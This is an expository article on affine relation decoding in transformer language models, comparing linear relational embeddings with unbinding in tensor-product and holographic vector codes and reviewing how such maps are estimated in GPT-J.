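# Affine relation decoding as a candidate unbinding operation in language models

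## Reading a fact from a subject's vector

Affine relation decoding reads a fact out of a language model's internal state with one matrix multiplication and one addition. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. After training on enough text, it can complete factual sentences, such as continuing "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The model uses dozens of layers of nonlinear computation to get from the name to the answer. For many relations, though not all, multiplying the model's vector for the subject, here "Miles Davis", by a single matrix and adding a fixed offset leads to the same word.

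This resembles unbinding, a linear operation from older research. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists designed codes that store several facts in one vector, and unbinding retrieves any one of them. If the maps in language models are unbinding operators, a model's vector for a person is something like a filled-in form, with a slot for each kind of fact. Otherwise, the vector may be a looser collection of associations from which a good deal of information can still be extracted with a matrix.

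### The parts of a fact and the parts of a model

The Miles Davis example comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which introduced affine maps to the study of these models. The fact has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet), which researchers often call an attribute of the subject. The same relation applies to other subjects, as in (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba), and other relations apply to Davis, such as his birthplace, Alton, Illinois.

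Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that much of this research relies on, has 28 layers. Each layer adds two updates to each token's vector. The first comes from attention, a set of parallel units called heads that bring in information from other positions in the text. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output head converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-J). The token with the highest score is the model's prediction.

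In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the subject representation is the hidden state at the last token of the name, taken at a middle layer. The model has to produce the answer at the final token, "the". In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the words "plays the" cannot affect the subject representation. If the same vector also supports a correct answer when the prompt asks about a birthplace instead, it must contain the information for both answers.

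### How a stored fact reaches the output

A stored fact is one that the model learned in training, while an in-context fact is given in the prompt. The usual account of how a transformer recalls a stored fact comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which traced the flow of information through GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that the model answered correctly. In this account, early and middle layers add many of the subject's attributes to its representation. Information about the relation then reaches the final token, and attention heads in later layers use it to extract the requested attribute.

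To measure the enrichment, they fed the subject representation from earlier layers directly to the output head and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the pianist and composer Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's list included "music", "piano" and "composition". They then counted how many of the 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half, far higher than at other positions in the prompt. In GPT-2, removing the early MLP updates at the subject's last token reduced the share by about 88 percent, while removing the attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent. The measure is crude because it counts related words, not facts. Finding "piano" on Busoni's list shows that the vector holds some association with pianos, but not whether it holds "piano" as the instrument he played.

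For the later steps, Geva and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to chosen words. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent, and the effect came in higher layers, so information about the relation reaches the final token first. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the eventual answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention update to the final token. In those cases, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average when they read the subject representation directly. Later layers therefore involve some selection, rather than just copying whatever is most prominent in the subject's vector.

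Newer models follow the same order. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, transplanted hidden states from one prompt to another in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moving the final token's state from a question about the language of France into one about its capital made the models answer "French" from the middle layers on. The same operation did not transfer a different country's answer until 10 to 16 layers later. Swapping the state at the country's token changed the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases from the earliest layers, so the information is present at the subject before it reaches the final token.

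The details of enrichment have held up less well. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's hidden states at one layer and checked whether the answer survived. On average, it survived from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, which agrees with the 2023 picture. But reaching that point took several layers, often not adjacent ones, and for over 80 percent of the facts a second, deeper set of layers could do the same job. They reject the common idea that facts sit in particular MLP layers, calling it simplistic. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers matter more than the MLP layers.

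Affine decoding depends more on whether the subject's vector is enough to recover an attribute than on which component wrote the attribute there. Hochman and colleagues also supplied the frozen vector to the later layers alone, while the earlier layers held the states of a different subject. Llama then missed the answer in 44.5 percent of cases. For those facts, later computation had also drawn on earlier states of the subject, which are unavailable to a map that reads a single vector. The test used the first layer at which freezing worked, so a vector from a later layer might do better.

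Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8b, another open model, extracts an answer by adding up several partial contributions. Some attention heads read a fixed kind of attribute from the subject whatever the question is. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, for example, one such head still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads attend to the words of the relation and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. The right answer scores highest because both kinds of head raise its score. By the same logic, part of the lead of "trumpet" would come from a general boost to instruments that doesn't depend on Miles Davis.

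### Affine maps and sums of vectors

An affine map multiplies its input by something fixed and then adds something fixed. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an everyday case: multiply by 1.8, add 32. For vectors the multiplier is a matrix W and the addition is a vector b, so that an input s becomes

R(s) = Ws + b.

Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in s, plus a constant. If b is zero, the map is strictly linear. In relation decoding, W and b are fixed for each relation, so "plays the instrument" uses the same pair for every musician and only s changes. This form fits the additive picture of recall fairly well, since b could provide the general push towards instruments and Ws the part that depends on the person. However, this split is an interpretation that the formula doesn't guarantee.

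Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, use the term relational linearity for the underlying hypothesis that, for a fixed relation, a linear map predicts the object's vector from the subject's. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that how well this holds depends largely on the information already in the subject representation, so the relation may matter less than the name suggests.

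A vector can store several items by superposition, that is, as the sum of their vectors. If those vectors point in sufficiently different directions, a matrix can act on one of them while mapping the rest nearly to zero. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports this arrangement in a one-layer transformer trained on random facts, where each subject's vector was a sum of its attributes' vectors.

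However, plain addition loses the information about which role each item fills. The sum of the vectors for Paris and London represents both cities, but it is the same for someone born in Paris who died in London as for someone born in London who died in Paris.

### Roles, fillers and unbinding

Role–filler codes deal with this. A football team sheet, for example, pairs each position with a name, such as goalkeeper with Ana and striker with Ben. It shows where each person is playing, which a bare list of names would not. The positions are roles and the names are fillers. Binding joins a role to its filler, so that "Ana in goal" differs from "Ana up front". Unbinding takes the whole sheet and the role "goalkeeper" and returns Ana. It should still return Ana if the coach replaces the striker.

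In a vector code, roles and fillers are themselves vectors. Binding combines a role and a filler into a new vector or matrix, superposition adds the bound pairs together, and unbinding takes the sum and a role and returns the filler, exactly or approximately. If a language model stores facts this way, its representation of the subject Miles Davis would be such a sum. "Instrument played" would be one role, with "trumpet" as its filler, and "birthplace" another, with "Alton". The affine map for a relation would unbind the filler of one role.

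### Linear relational embedding

Researchers represented relations as matrices before the transformer existed. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) aimed to predict missing facts from known ones. They learned a vector for each concept and a square matrix for each relation from a list of triplets, each containing two concepts and the relation between them. Multiplying the relation's matrix by the first concept's vector should give a vector close to the second concept's.

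Their simplest test used the numbers 0 to 9 with operations such as +3, wrapping around from 9 to 0. This can be solved by hand in two dimensions by placing the ten numbers on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and making each operation a rotation. For example, 4 is at 144 degrees, and +3 rotates it by 108 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. The learning procedure found an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible triplets and then completed all 90 correctly.

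Simply minimising the distance between the product and the right answer has a useless solution in which every vector shrinks to zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead treated the product Wa, for a first concept a, as a noisy copy of some concept's vector. Each candidate v gets a probability proportional to exp(−‖Wa − v‖²), and training raises the probability of the correct one relative to the others, which pulls the right answer closer and pushes wrong ones away.

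A harder test used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 112 triplets for relations such as father, aunt and nephew. With vectors of only three dimensions, the method correctly completed 12 triplets held out of training. In one run, these included both triplets naming the aunts of a boy called Colin, so it had to infer them from the rest of the tree. Earlier neural networks typically made one or two mistakes with four triplets held out. The method also worked on one author's real family, with 49 people and 644 triplets, for which six dimensions were enough.

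Most of the system's mistakes on unseen facts in the real family came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes a man his own brother. The 2000 report attributes this to the lack of any explicit mechanism for variable binding, which would keep track of which person is which across the parts of a rule. Paccanaro and Hinton's follow-up, *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, adds that nothing in the training data rules out being one's own brother.

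That follow-up also used matrices in a way much closer to binding. To encode a short sentence as a tree, the system multiplied each word's vector by matrices that depended on the word's position, then added the results, so "girl" as the second word contributed something different from "girl" as the fourth. A separate pair of matrices split the sum back into its parts. After training on a small set of four-word sentences, the system could generate all the well-formed sentences that its vocabulary allowed, and no others. The designers had given this system one operation for filling slots and another for reading them, but the family-tree model had neither. Its vectors for people were whatever made the relation matrices give the right answers, and a matrix could find someone's father even though no operation had put him into a "father" slot.

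Hernandez and colleagues' version for language models adds the offset b and differs from the original in two other ways. First, Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors to make the relations linear, whereas a language model's vectors come from learning to predict text and researchers estimate the map afterwards, so they discover any linearity rather than impose it. Second, the original matrices mapped one concept to another in a single shared space, so a product could serve as the input to the next relation. In a transformer, the map takes a subject representation in a middle layer to a hidden state near the output.

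An affine map that reads an attribute from a subject's vector may be doing something other than unbinding. Paccanaro and Hinton note that, with enough dimensions, vectors and matrices can be chosen to satisfy any set of two-place facts. If each subject has only one answer, for example, giving every concept its own axis lets each matrix act as a lookup table. Accuracy on subjects that weren't used to fit the map rules out a bare lookup table, but not every alternative. The map might produce "trumpet" for Miles Davis because his vector strongly encodes "jazz", without using any slot for instruments. Showing that the map is unbinding would require a test that distinguishes unbinding from these alternatives.

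## What makes an operation an unbinding

Unbinding has an exact algebraic definition in role–filler codes, which makes it testable. These codes bind roles to fillers in different ways, and only some recover the filler exactly, but they have enough in common to show what a language model's affine maps would have to do to count as unbinding operators.

### Tensor products

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) introduced the tensor product representation (TPR), the code that most later work starts from. Smolensky developed it in reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks had no adequate way to represent structured objects such as sentences.

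In a TPR, every role has a vector r and every filler has a vector f. Binding takes their outer product, the matrix f rᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of f times the j-th number of r. Superposition adds these matrices, so a structure with n pairs is

H = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ.

Multiplying H by the unbinding vector uᵢ unbinds role i. This vector has a dot product of 1 with rᵢ and 0 with every other role vector in the structure. Each term fⱼrⱼᵀuᵢ in the product is fⱼ times the number rⱼ·uᵢ, which is 0 unless j = i, so Huᵢ = fᵢ.

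Unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky proved that unbinding is then exact, provided that each role has a single filler. If a musician plays two instruments, unbinding the instrument role returns the sum of the two instruments' vectors. The fillers don't have to meet any condition, so they can resemble each other, and one filler can occupy several roles.

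Take a tiny version of Miles Davis with two roles, "instrument played" with r₁ = (1, 0) and "birthplace" with r₂ = (1, 1). The fillers are trumpet = (1, 0) and Alton = (0, 1). Writing each matrix as a list of its rows, the two outer products are [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [1, 1]], and their sum is H = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. The unbinding vectors are u₁ = (1, −1) and u₂ = (0, 1). For instance, u₁·r₁ = 1 and u₁·r₂ = 1 − 1 = 0, as required. Both fillers come back exactly:

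Hu₁ = (1 − 0, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which is trumpet

Hu₂ = (0, 1), which is Alton.

Reading H with a role vector rᵢ itself is simpler than reading it with uᵢ, because computing uᵢ requires knowing all the roles. Smolensky calls this self-addressing unbinding. It gives the right filler, up to a change of scale, when the role vectors are orthogonal. Otherwise the result also contains each wrong filler fⱼ, with a weight of (rⱼ·rᵢ)/(rᵢ·rᵢ) relative to the right one. For example, Hr₁ = (1, 1), which contains trumpet and Alton equally. Hr₂ = (1, 2) contains trumpet with only ½ the weight of Alton, so comparing the result with both fillers would still pick out Alton.

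Exact unbinding amplifies noise when roles are similar. If the birthplace vector were (1, 0.1), almost parallel to r₁, then u₁ would be (1, −10), and reading with this long vector would magnify any noise in H about tenfold.

An operation can be an unbinding even if the hidden state has no visible slots. If each role vector is a single 1 with zeros elsewhere, every filler gets its own block of numbers. Smolensky points out that a code with distributed role vectors behaves in essentially the same way as long as the processing is linear, because a linear change of coordinates turns one arrangement into the other. Inspecting the individual numbers in a hidden state therefore can't show whether it has slots.

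### Codes of fixed size

A TPR is larger than its parts. With 1,000 numbers per role and per filler, H has a million entries, and using H as a filler in a bigger structure multiplies the size again. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoided this growth with circular convolution, which binds two vectors of n numbers into one vector of n numbers:

(r ⊛ f)ⱼ = Σₖ rₖ fⱼ₋ₖ,

where the subscripts wrap around from n − 1 to 0. Each number in the result is the sum of one wrapped diagonal of the outer product, so this is a compressed form of Smolensky's binding.

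To get the filler back, Plate convolves the result with r*, which is r with the entries after the first in reverse order. Convolution is associative, so r* ⊛ (r ⊛ f) = (r* ⊛ r) ⊛ f. If the entries of r are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n, then r* ⊛ r is close to (1, 0, …, 0), and convolving with that vector changes nothing. The output is therefore f plus noise, and any other pairs in the sum add more noise. To remove the noise, the system needs a clean-up memory, a list of all valid items from which it picks the one nearest to the output.

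Plate tried this with vectors of 512 numbers. "Mark ate the fish" was the sum of a vector for eating, an agent role bound to Mark and an object role bound to the fish. Unbinding the agent role gave a vector whose dot product was 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. John and Paul scored that high because the vectors for people shared components, such as one for "person". For "John ate", which has no object, unbinding the object role gave a vector whose dot product with any item was no higher than 0.07.

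Many vectors also have an exact inverse under convolution, which undoes a single binding perfectly. Plate found this inverse a poor choice in most cases because it magnifies noise and the contributions of other pairs. The exact and approximate inverses are the same only for vectors that Plate calls unitary.

In another family of codes, a role is a matrix instead of a vector. Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, bind by multiplying the filler by the role's matrix, so Davis would be M₁ times trumpet plus M₂ times Alton. They showed that the matrices can be random, but random matrices differ in how much they stretch a vector, so one role can outweigh another, and the imbalance gets worse when structures are nested. Gallant (2022), in *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures*, solved this with orthogonal matrices, which preserve length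 and whose inverse is their transpose. Paccanaro and Hinton's sentence encoder belongs to the same family, with learned matrices for the word positions.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, note a resemblance to transformers, since an attention head also multiplies information from another token by a matrix and adds the result to the hidden state. They consider the match inexact because single heads have low-rank matrices, which discard much of their input, and because nothing guarantees that different heads write in nearly orthogonal directions.

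An operation can undo a binding exactly and still fail to recover the filler exactly from a sum of bound pairs. With orthogonal matrices, applying the transpose of M₁ to M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ gives f₁ + M₁ᵀM₂f₂, where the second term is interference. Exclusive-or on binary vectors has the same limitation. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) classes it as a self-inverse binding with an exact inverse. Combining a filler with the same role twice restores it exactly, but only if no other pair has been mixed in.

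The tensor, convolution and matrix codes can all be written in one form. With the role fixed, convolution is multiplication by a matrix, as Plate notes, and so is taking the outer product and laying out the result as one long vector. A structure is then

x = B₁f₁ + B₂f₂ + … + Bₙfₙ,

and exact unbinding of role i needs a matrix Uᵢ for which UᵢBᵢ is the identity and UᵢBⱼ is zero for every other role. Whether such a matrix exists is largely a matter of room. If fillers vary in m dimensions, n roles need nm dimensions to stay out of each other's way. A TPR has that room whenever its role vectors are linearly independent. In Plate's and Gallant's codes, a single filler can already use the full width of the vector, so the room runs out at the second pair.

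Each of GPT-J's hidden states has 4,096 dimensions. If fillers took up 100 dimensions, a hidden state could hold at most 40 roles that a matrix could read without interference. A model that stored hundreds of relations in this way would need approximate unbinding followed by some kind of clean-up. The output head could do the clean-up, so a correct top token doesn't show whether the unbinding was exact.

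Approximate codes become less accurate as they store more pairs, at a rate the algebra predicts. For random role vectors in N dimensions, Smolensky calculated that the average size of one intrusion falls as 1/√N. It is about 0.025 for N = 1,000, so with about 40 pairs the sizes of the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler. Smolensky calls this estimate very conservative, because intrusions have different signs and partly cancel. Plate counted errors after clean-up and found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the length of the vector. A vector of 512 numbers comfortably stores three pairs drawn from 1,024 possible items.

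### How unbinding looks from outside

A hidden state has no labelled rows and columns, so nobody should expect it to be a TPR in raw form. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a looser hypothesis, that a network's vector is an affine image of a TPR. Stack the columns of H into one long vector x, and the hypothesis is that

s = Px + p,

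where the matrix P and the vector p are the same for every structure.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive what unbinding looks like under this hypothesis. First, recover x from s. This is possible if P is invertible on the codes used, which means that some matrix P⁺ satisfies P⁺Px = x for every x that occurs. Then x = P⁺(s − p). Next, unbind. Multiplying H by uᵢ takes a fixed weighted sum of its columns, which is the same as multiplying x by a fixed matrix Uᵢ. So

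fᵢ = UᵢP⁺(s − p),

which is an affine function of s. Zhang and McCoy finish by scoring fᵢ against the possible fillers. An LRE ends instead at a hidden state near the model's output, so suppose that the model gets from a filler to that state by a further affine map, Cf + c. The whole path from subject to object is then

R(s) = CUᵢP⁺s + (c − CUᵢP⁺p).

For each role, the matrix multiplying s and everything in the brackets are fixed, so the expression has the form Ws + b. Unbinding would therefore look like an LRE to someone who could see only the subject representations and the answers.

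In the Miles Davis example, x = (1, 1, 0, 1). Unbinding the instrument subtracts the last two numbers from the first two, which gives (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0). Unbinding the birthplace copies the last two, which gives (0, 1) for Alton. If the model adds 1 to every number, so that s = (2, 2, 1, 2), the subtraction still gives the correct instrument because the added ones cancel. Copying the last two numbers now gives (1, 2), which needs an offset of (−1, −1) to give Alton. An offset in an LRE is therefore compatible with unbinding, even though unbinding itself is strictly linear.

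The condition on P can be hard to meet in practice. One network that Zhang and McCoy studied has 256 numbers in its hidden state, while the TPR they fitted to it has 4,096, so P cannot be invertible in general. It can still be invertible on the codes used, because the network handles sequences of six symbols from a vocabulary of 20. That allows only 120 pairs of symbol and position, and sums of 120 vectors fit into 256 dimensions. Even so, they had to tune the inverse to damp the directions that P shrinks almost to nothing. In another network, an inverse recovered the TPR from P's output but not from the network's real hidden states, although the output and the hidden states were closely correlated.

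The derivation also predicts that the maps for different relations share P, p, C and c, and differ only in uᵢ. Smolensky described a single network that can unbind any role. One set of units holds the structure, another receives the unbinding vector, and the sum of their products gives the filler. An LRE has a separate matrix for each relation, but all those matrices could come from one operation of this kind. This is trivially true if the role vectors can have as many dimensions as there are relations, because each role vector can then select one matrix from the list. A shared operation is therefore informative only if it needs fewer dimensions than that, or if it works for a relation that wasn't used to fit it.

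*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes attention as the shared operation, with the query as the role, the keys as stored roles and the values as fillers. This should approximate unbinding best when the keys are nearly orthogonal and attention falls on few positions. The proposal suits facts spread over a prompt better than facts stored about one subject, because attention weights choose between positions in the text. Davis's instrument and birthplace are both in the hidden state at one position, and a given head extracts the same vector from that position whatever the query is. To switch from instrument to birthplace, the model would have to rely on different heads or on later layers. Some of the heads described by Chughtai and colleagues extract a fixed kind of attribute regardless of the question, so the heads look more like a set of separate operations than like one operation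 that takes the role as an argument.

### Why an affine map need not be unbinding

If a model unbinds in this way, an affine map will fit. The converse fails, for several reasons.

An affine map on d dimensions can send up to d + 1 points to any chosen targets, provided the points are affinely independent, meaning that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. For example, in two dimensions, Miles Davis could be at (0, 0), Carol Jantsch at (1, 0) and Ferruccio Busoni at (0, 1). If b is the vector for trumpet and the columns of W are tuba − trumpet and piano − trumpet, the map Wx + b gives all three musicians the right instrument. If the instruments are shuffled, a different map fits just as perfectly. With GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, an affine map can fit up to 4,097 subjects in this way, so a perfect fit to known subjects does not show that the map captures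 the relation. A fourth musician does provide a test, because the map must send someone at (1, 1) to tuba + piano − trumpet, which may or may not lead to the right instrument.

A map can be right about new subjects without using any information from their vectors, because a fixed offset can supply a common answer. If nine in ten subjects share the same answer, a map with W = 0 and b equal to that answer is right 90 percent of the time. A map can also rely on a correlated attribute, such as someone's birthplace instead of their language. Changing only the birthplace in the subject's vector and checking whether the predicted language changes would reveal this.

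The hardest alternative to rule out is a code in which attributes are readable but roles share no fillers, which McCoy and colleagues describe as having a separate vector for each role–filler pair. "Born in Paris" and "died in Paris" would have no more in common than "born in Paris" and "died in Lima". As long as these vectors are all linearly independent, a matrix can send each "born in" vector to the right city and every other vector to zero. That matrix would work on new subjects, and changing someone's birthplace would not change their place of death. Yet the model would have no shared representation of Paris for the two roles.

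McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, because doing so would require an independent vector for every combination of a word and a position. Their argument seems stronger for sentences, where almost any noun can be the subject or the object, than for stored facts. In stored facts, cities fill only a few roles and instruments even fewer, so the number of pairs is more manageable.

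This rival is also formally a TPR. It is the case Smolensky calls purely local, in which each filler and each role has its own axis. P then has one column per filler-role pair, and each column can be any vector. So the claim that a hidden state is an affine image of a TPR excludes very little unless the filler vectors have fewer dimensions than there are fillers. The substantive claim is that the model reuses a compact code for fillers across roles.

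The maps' outputs can't show whether roles share a filler code, because a birthplace map and a place-of-death map both have to lead to the word "Paris" and so will produce much the same vector for it. The directions in the subject's vector don't settle this either. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that in a matrix code, one concept produces a different vector in each role, and they call these vectors echo features. "Born in Paris" and "died in Paris" would then point in different directions even though they share a filler code. Unlike in the rival account, a single matrix would map every "born in" vector to the matching "died in" vector.

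A more direct test is to leave out a combination, for example by estimating the birthplace map without anyone born in Paris. If fillers share a compact code, the other cities can cover all of the code's dimensions, and the map should also work for Paris. If each role-filler pair has a separate vector, the other cities carry no information about "born in Paris", so the map has no basis for decoding it.

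### Three senses of "inverse"

"Inverse" can mean three different operations here, and success at one of them is weak evidence about the others.

An unbinding operation takes the subject's vector and returns a filler. Smolensky's uᵢ, Plate's r* and Gallant's transposed matrices all do this. If LREs are unbinding operators, they do the same when run forwards.

Researchers can edit a subject by inverting the LRE's reading map. They choose the answer they want and solve for a subject vector from which the LRE would read it. Many vectors satisfy this condition, and the pseudoinverse gives the one that changes the subject least. This edit can differ from binding a new filler. In the worked example, suppose tuba is (−1, 0). Adding (tuba − trumpet)r₁ᵀ to H binds tuba in place of trumpet and gives [[−1, 0], [1, 1]]. Reading with u₁ then gives tuba, and reading with u₂ still gives Alton. The smallest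 change that makes u₁ give tuba produces [[0, 1], [1, 1]] instead. Reading this matrix with u₂ gives (1, 1), a mixture of trumpet and Alton, so the edit damages the birthplace while correctly changing the instrument. The two changes would be the same here if the role vectors were at right angles.

The reverse question, "Who plays the trumpet?", gives an object and asks for subjects. No operation on Davis's vector alone can answer it, because the answer includes every other trumpeter. A model could therefore unbind perfectly and still be unable to name a trumpeter. Within one structure, however, Smolensky's algebra does let a filler be used to retrieve its role, because the outer product treats roles and fillers alike. Multiplying the transpose of H by trumpet gives (1, 0), which is r₁, so the trumpet is the instrument Davis played. For someone who was born and died in Paris, the same operation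 with "Paris" would return the sum of two roles.

### Six conditions

The algebra and its rivals suggest six conditions for calling an affine map an unbinding operator. The conditions need to be tested together because the code with a separate vector for each pair can meet several of them.

1. The map works on new subjects. It has to give the right answer for subjects that played no part in estimating it, and do better than a constant answer would.

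2. The same filler code serves different roles. A map should be able to read a filler in a role where the data used to estimate it never included that filler, as in the Paris test.

3. One shared operation takes the role as an argument. Given the vector for a further role, it should read that role without a newly estimated matrix.

4. Replacing one filler leaves the others intact. Changing Davis's trumpet to a tuba should change what the instrument map reads, but Davis should still come from Alton.

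5. Binding followed by unbinding returns the filler. This requires finding the operation that writes a filler into the subject's vector, as well as the one that reads it. In an approximate code, the result only has to be close enough for clean-up to choose the right item. Small errors can accumulate, however: Plate found that repeatedly adding an item to a stored stack and removing it again gradually corrupts the items underneath.

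6. Errors grow with crowding as the algebra predicts. Interference should increase with the number of stored pairs and with the similarity of their roles, and decrease with the number of dimensions. It should also consist of the subject's own other fillers, so a faulty reading of Davis's instrument should contain traces of Alton.

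## Estimating the affine map in trained language models

For GPT-J, the matrix W has nearly 17 million entries, but for many relations the model answers correctly for only a few dozen subjects. Those answers are far too few to determine W. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues instead derived W from the model itself, by calculating how its output responds to small changes in the subject's vector. In 2026, two other groups fitted maps to far more examples and found linear structure that the 2023 method had missed.

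### The Jacobian method

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the subject representation at some layer, and o the hidden state at the final token after the last layer, which the output head turns into "trumpet". The layers in between compute

o = F(s, c),

where c is the context, meaning the rest of the prompt and the hidden states at its other positions. F is nonlinear, but around any one subject s₀ it has a tangent, just as a smooth curve does:

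F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀).

W is the Jacobian of F with respect to s, evaluated at s₀. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of o changes as the j-th number of s changes. The first-order approximation F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) can be rewritten as the affine map Ws + b, with b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀.

One prompt is therefore enough to produce a map, but the tangent at Miles Davis's vector is only sure to be accurate very close to that vector. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobians and the offsets from eight subjects of the same relation. Each prompt began with the other seven facts as worked examples ("Cat Stevens plays the guitar" and so on), which made the model more likely to answer with an instrument. Eight was the most that fitted on their graphics card, and for most relations the scores levelled off after about five.

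The averaged map is meant to hold for a whole relation. A linear map for a single input is easy to obtain. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that freezing a model's normalisation, activation and attention terms at their values for one input leaves a linear system that reproduces the output for that input almost exactly. But that matrix is different for every input, whereas an LRE has to use the same matrix for every musician.

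The worked examples come before the name, so Davis's vector might contain information from them that the question is about instruments. To test whether the maps relied on this, Hernandez and colleagues applied the finished maps to vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name. Faithfulness was similar, so the maps must be using information that the model produces from the name alone.

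The method also treats the context as fixed, so W misses any information that reaches the answer from the subject's earlier layers, as Hochman and colleagues found in Llama. The bias b can capture only the average effect of that information over the eight examples.

### Why the map needs a scale factor

Averaging gives the right W and b if F is an affine map plus an error, and both the error and its derivative average to zero over the subjects. In that case, W would correctly predict how much the output changes between one subject and another. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by integrating the true Jacobian along the straight line between pairs of subjects. The assumption failed because W consistently underestimated the change. The real change was about 2.5 times the predicted one for athletes' sports, 3.1 times for the category an object belongs to, 4.2 times for capital cities and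 4.3 times for the birthplaces that names suggest.

They connect the problem with layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size, so a map can predict the direction of a change correctly but get its magnitude wrong. Slopes measured at individual points can be too shallow, as on an S-shaped curve. The function tanh x rises from −0.91 to 0.91 between x = −1.5 and x = 1.5, but most of the rise is in the middle, and the slope at either end is only 0.18. Extrapolating from that slope would predict a rise of 0.54 instead of 1.81. F may be similarly flat around subjects for which the model has a clear answer.

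The remedy is to multiply W by a constant β greater than 1:

R(s) = βWs + b.

The size of Ws matters because of what it competes with. Let s̄ be the average of the eight subject vectors and ō the average of the eight final states. If the eight Jacobians are roughly alike, b is about ō − Ws̄, and the map without β is

R(s) ≈ ō + W(s − s̄).

The map's output for each subject is the shared average answer ō plus a correction for how that subject differs from the average. If the correction is too small, ō dominates, and most subjects get the same object. Suppose ō gives "guitar" a score of 5 and "trumpet" a score of 3, and Davis's correction adds 1 to "trumpet". "Guitar" still scores higher, by 5 to 4. Multiplying the correction by β = 2.25 raises "trumpet" to 5.25, which puts it ahead of "guitar".

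The choice of β had a large effect on faithfulness in GPT-J. At β = 0, all subjects of a relation get the same answer, and faithfulness averaged 0.17 over the relations. It rose to 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.59 at β = 2.25, then declined slowly to 0.52 at β = 5. Hernandez and colleagues used one β for each model. They chose 2.25 for GPT-J because faithfulness and edit success agreed best there, although faithfulness was just as high at 2. All four ratios they had measured are above 2.25, so β is a rough correction rather than a measured slope. Still, a single number shared by 47 relations can hardly encode their answers.

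*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that in GPT-J and Llama-7b, the averaged Jacobian without the offset did nearly as well as the full affine map on morphological relations (those between forms of a word). Whether or not the map needs an offset, it could still be unbinding.

### Results on 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues compiled 47 relations with about 11,000 subject–object pairs. Of these pairs, 9,696 belonged to 26 factual relations, such as the instrument a person plays or the country a landmark is in. The other relations covered common sense (the colour of a fruit), language (the past tense of a verb) and bias (the gender a model associates with an occupation).

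They tested each model only on facts it completed correctly, which was about half of the pairs for GPT-J. They scored only the first token of each answer. On these facts, the model's top token is the first token of the correct object, so a prediction matches the model's exactly when it is correct. They repeated each test 24 times with different sets of eight examples, which matters for the smallest relations, where only about ten subjects were left to test.

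Faithfulness averaged 0.59 but varied widely between relations, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In 48 percent of the relations, the map recovered the answer for more than half of the subjects, while for a few relations it failed almost completely. The layer for each relation was chosen to maximise edit success, and choosing it to maximise faithfulness would have given a higher mean.

The wording of the prompt made little difference to faithfulness, which stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 across four ways of asking for a country's capital. Relations that were easy to decode in GPT-J also tended to be easy in two other models. The rank correlation with GPT-J's scores across relations was 0.85 for GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B.

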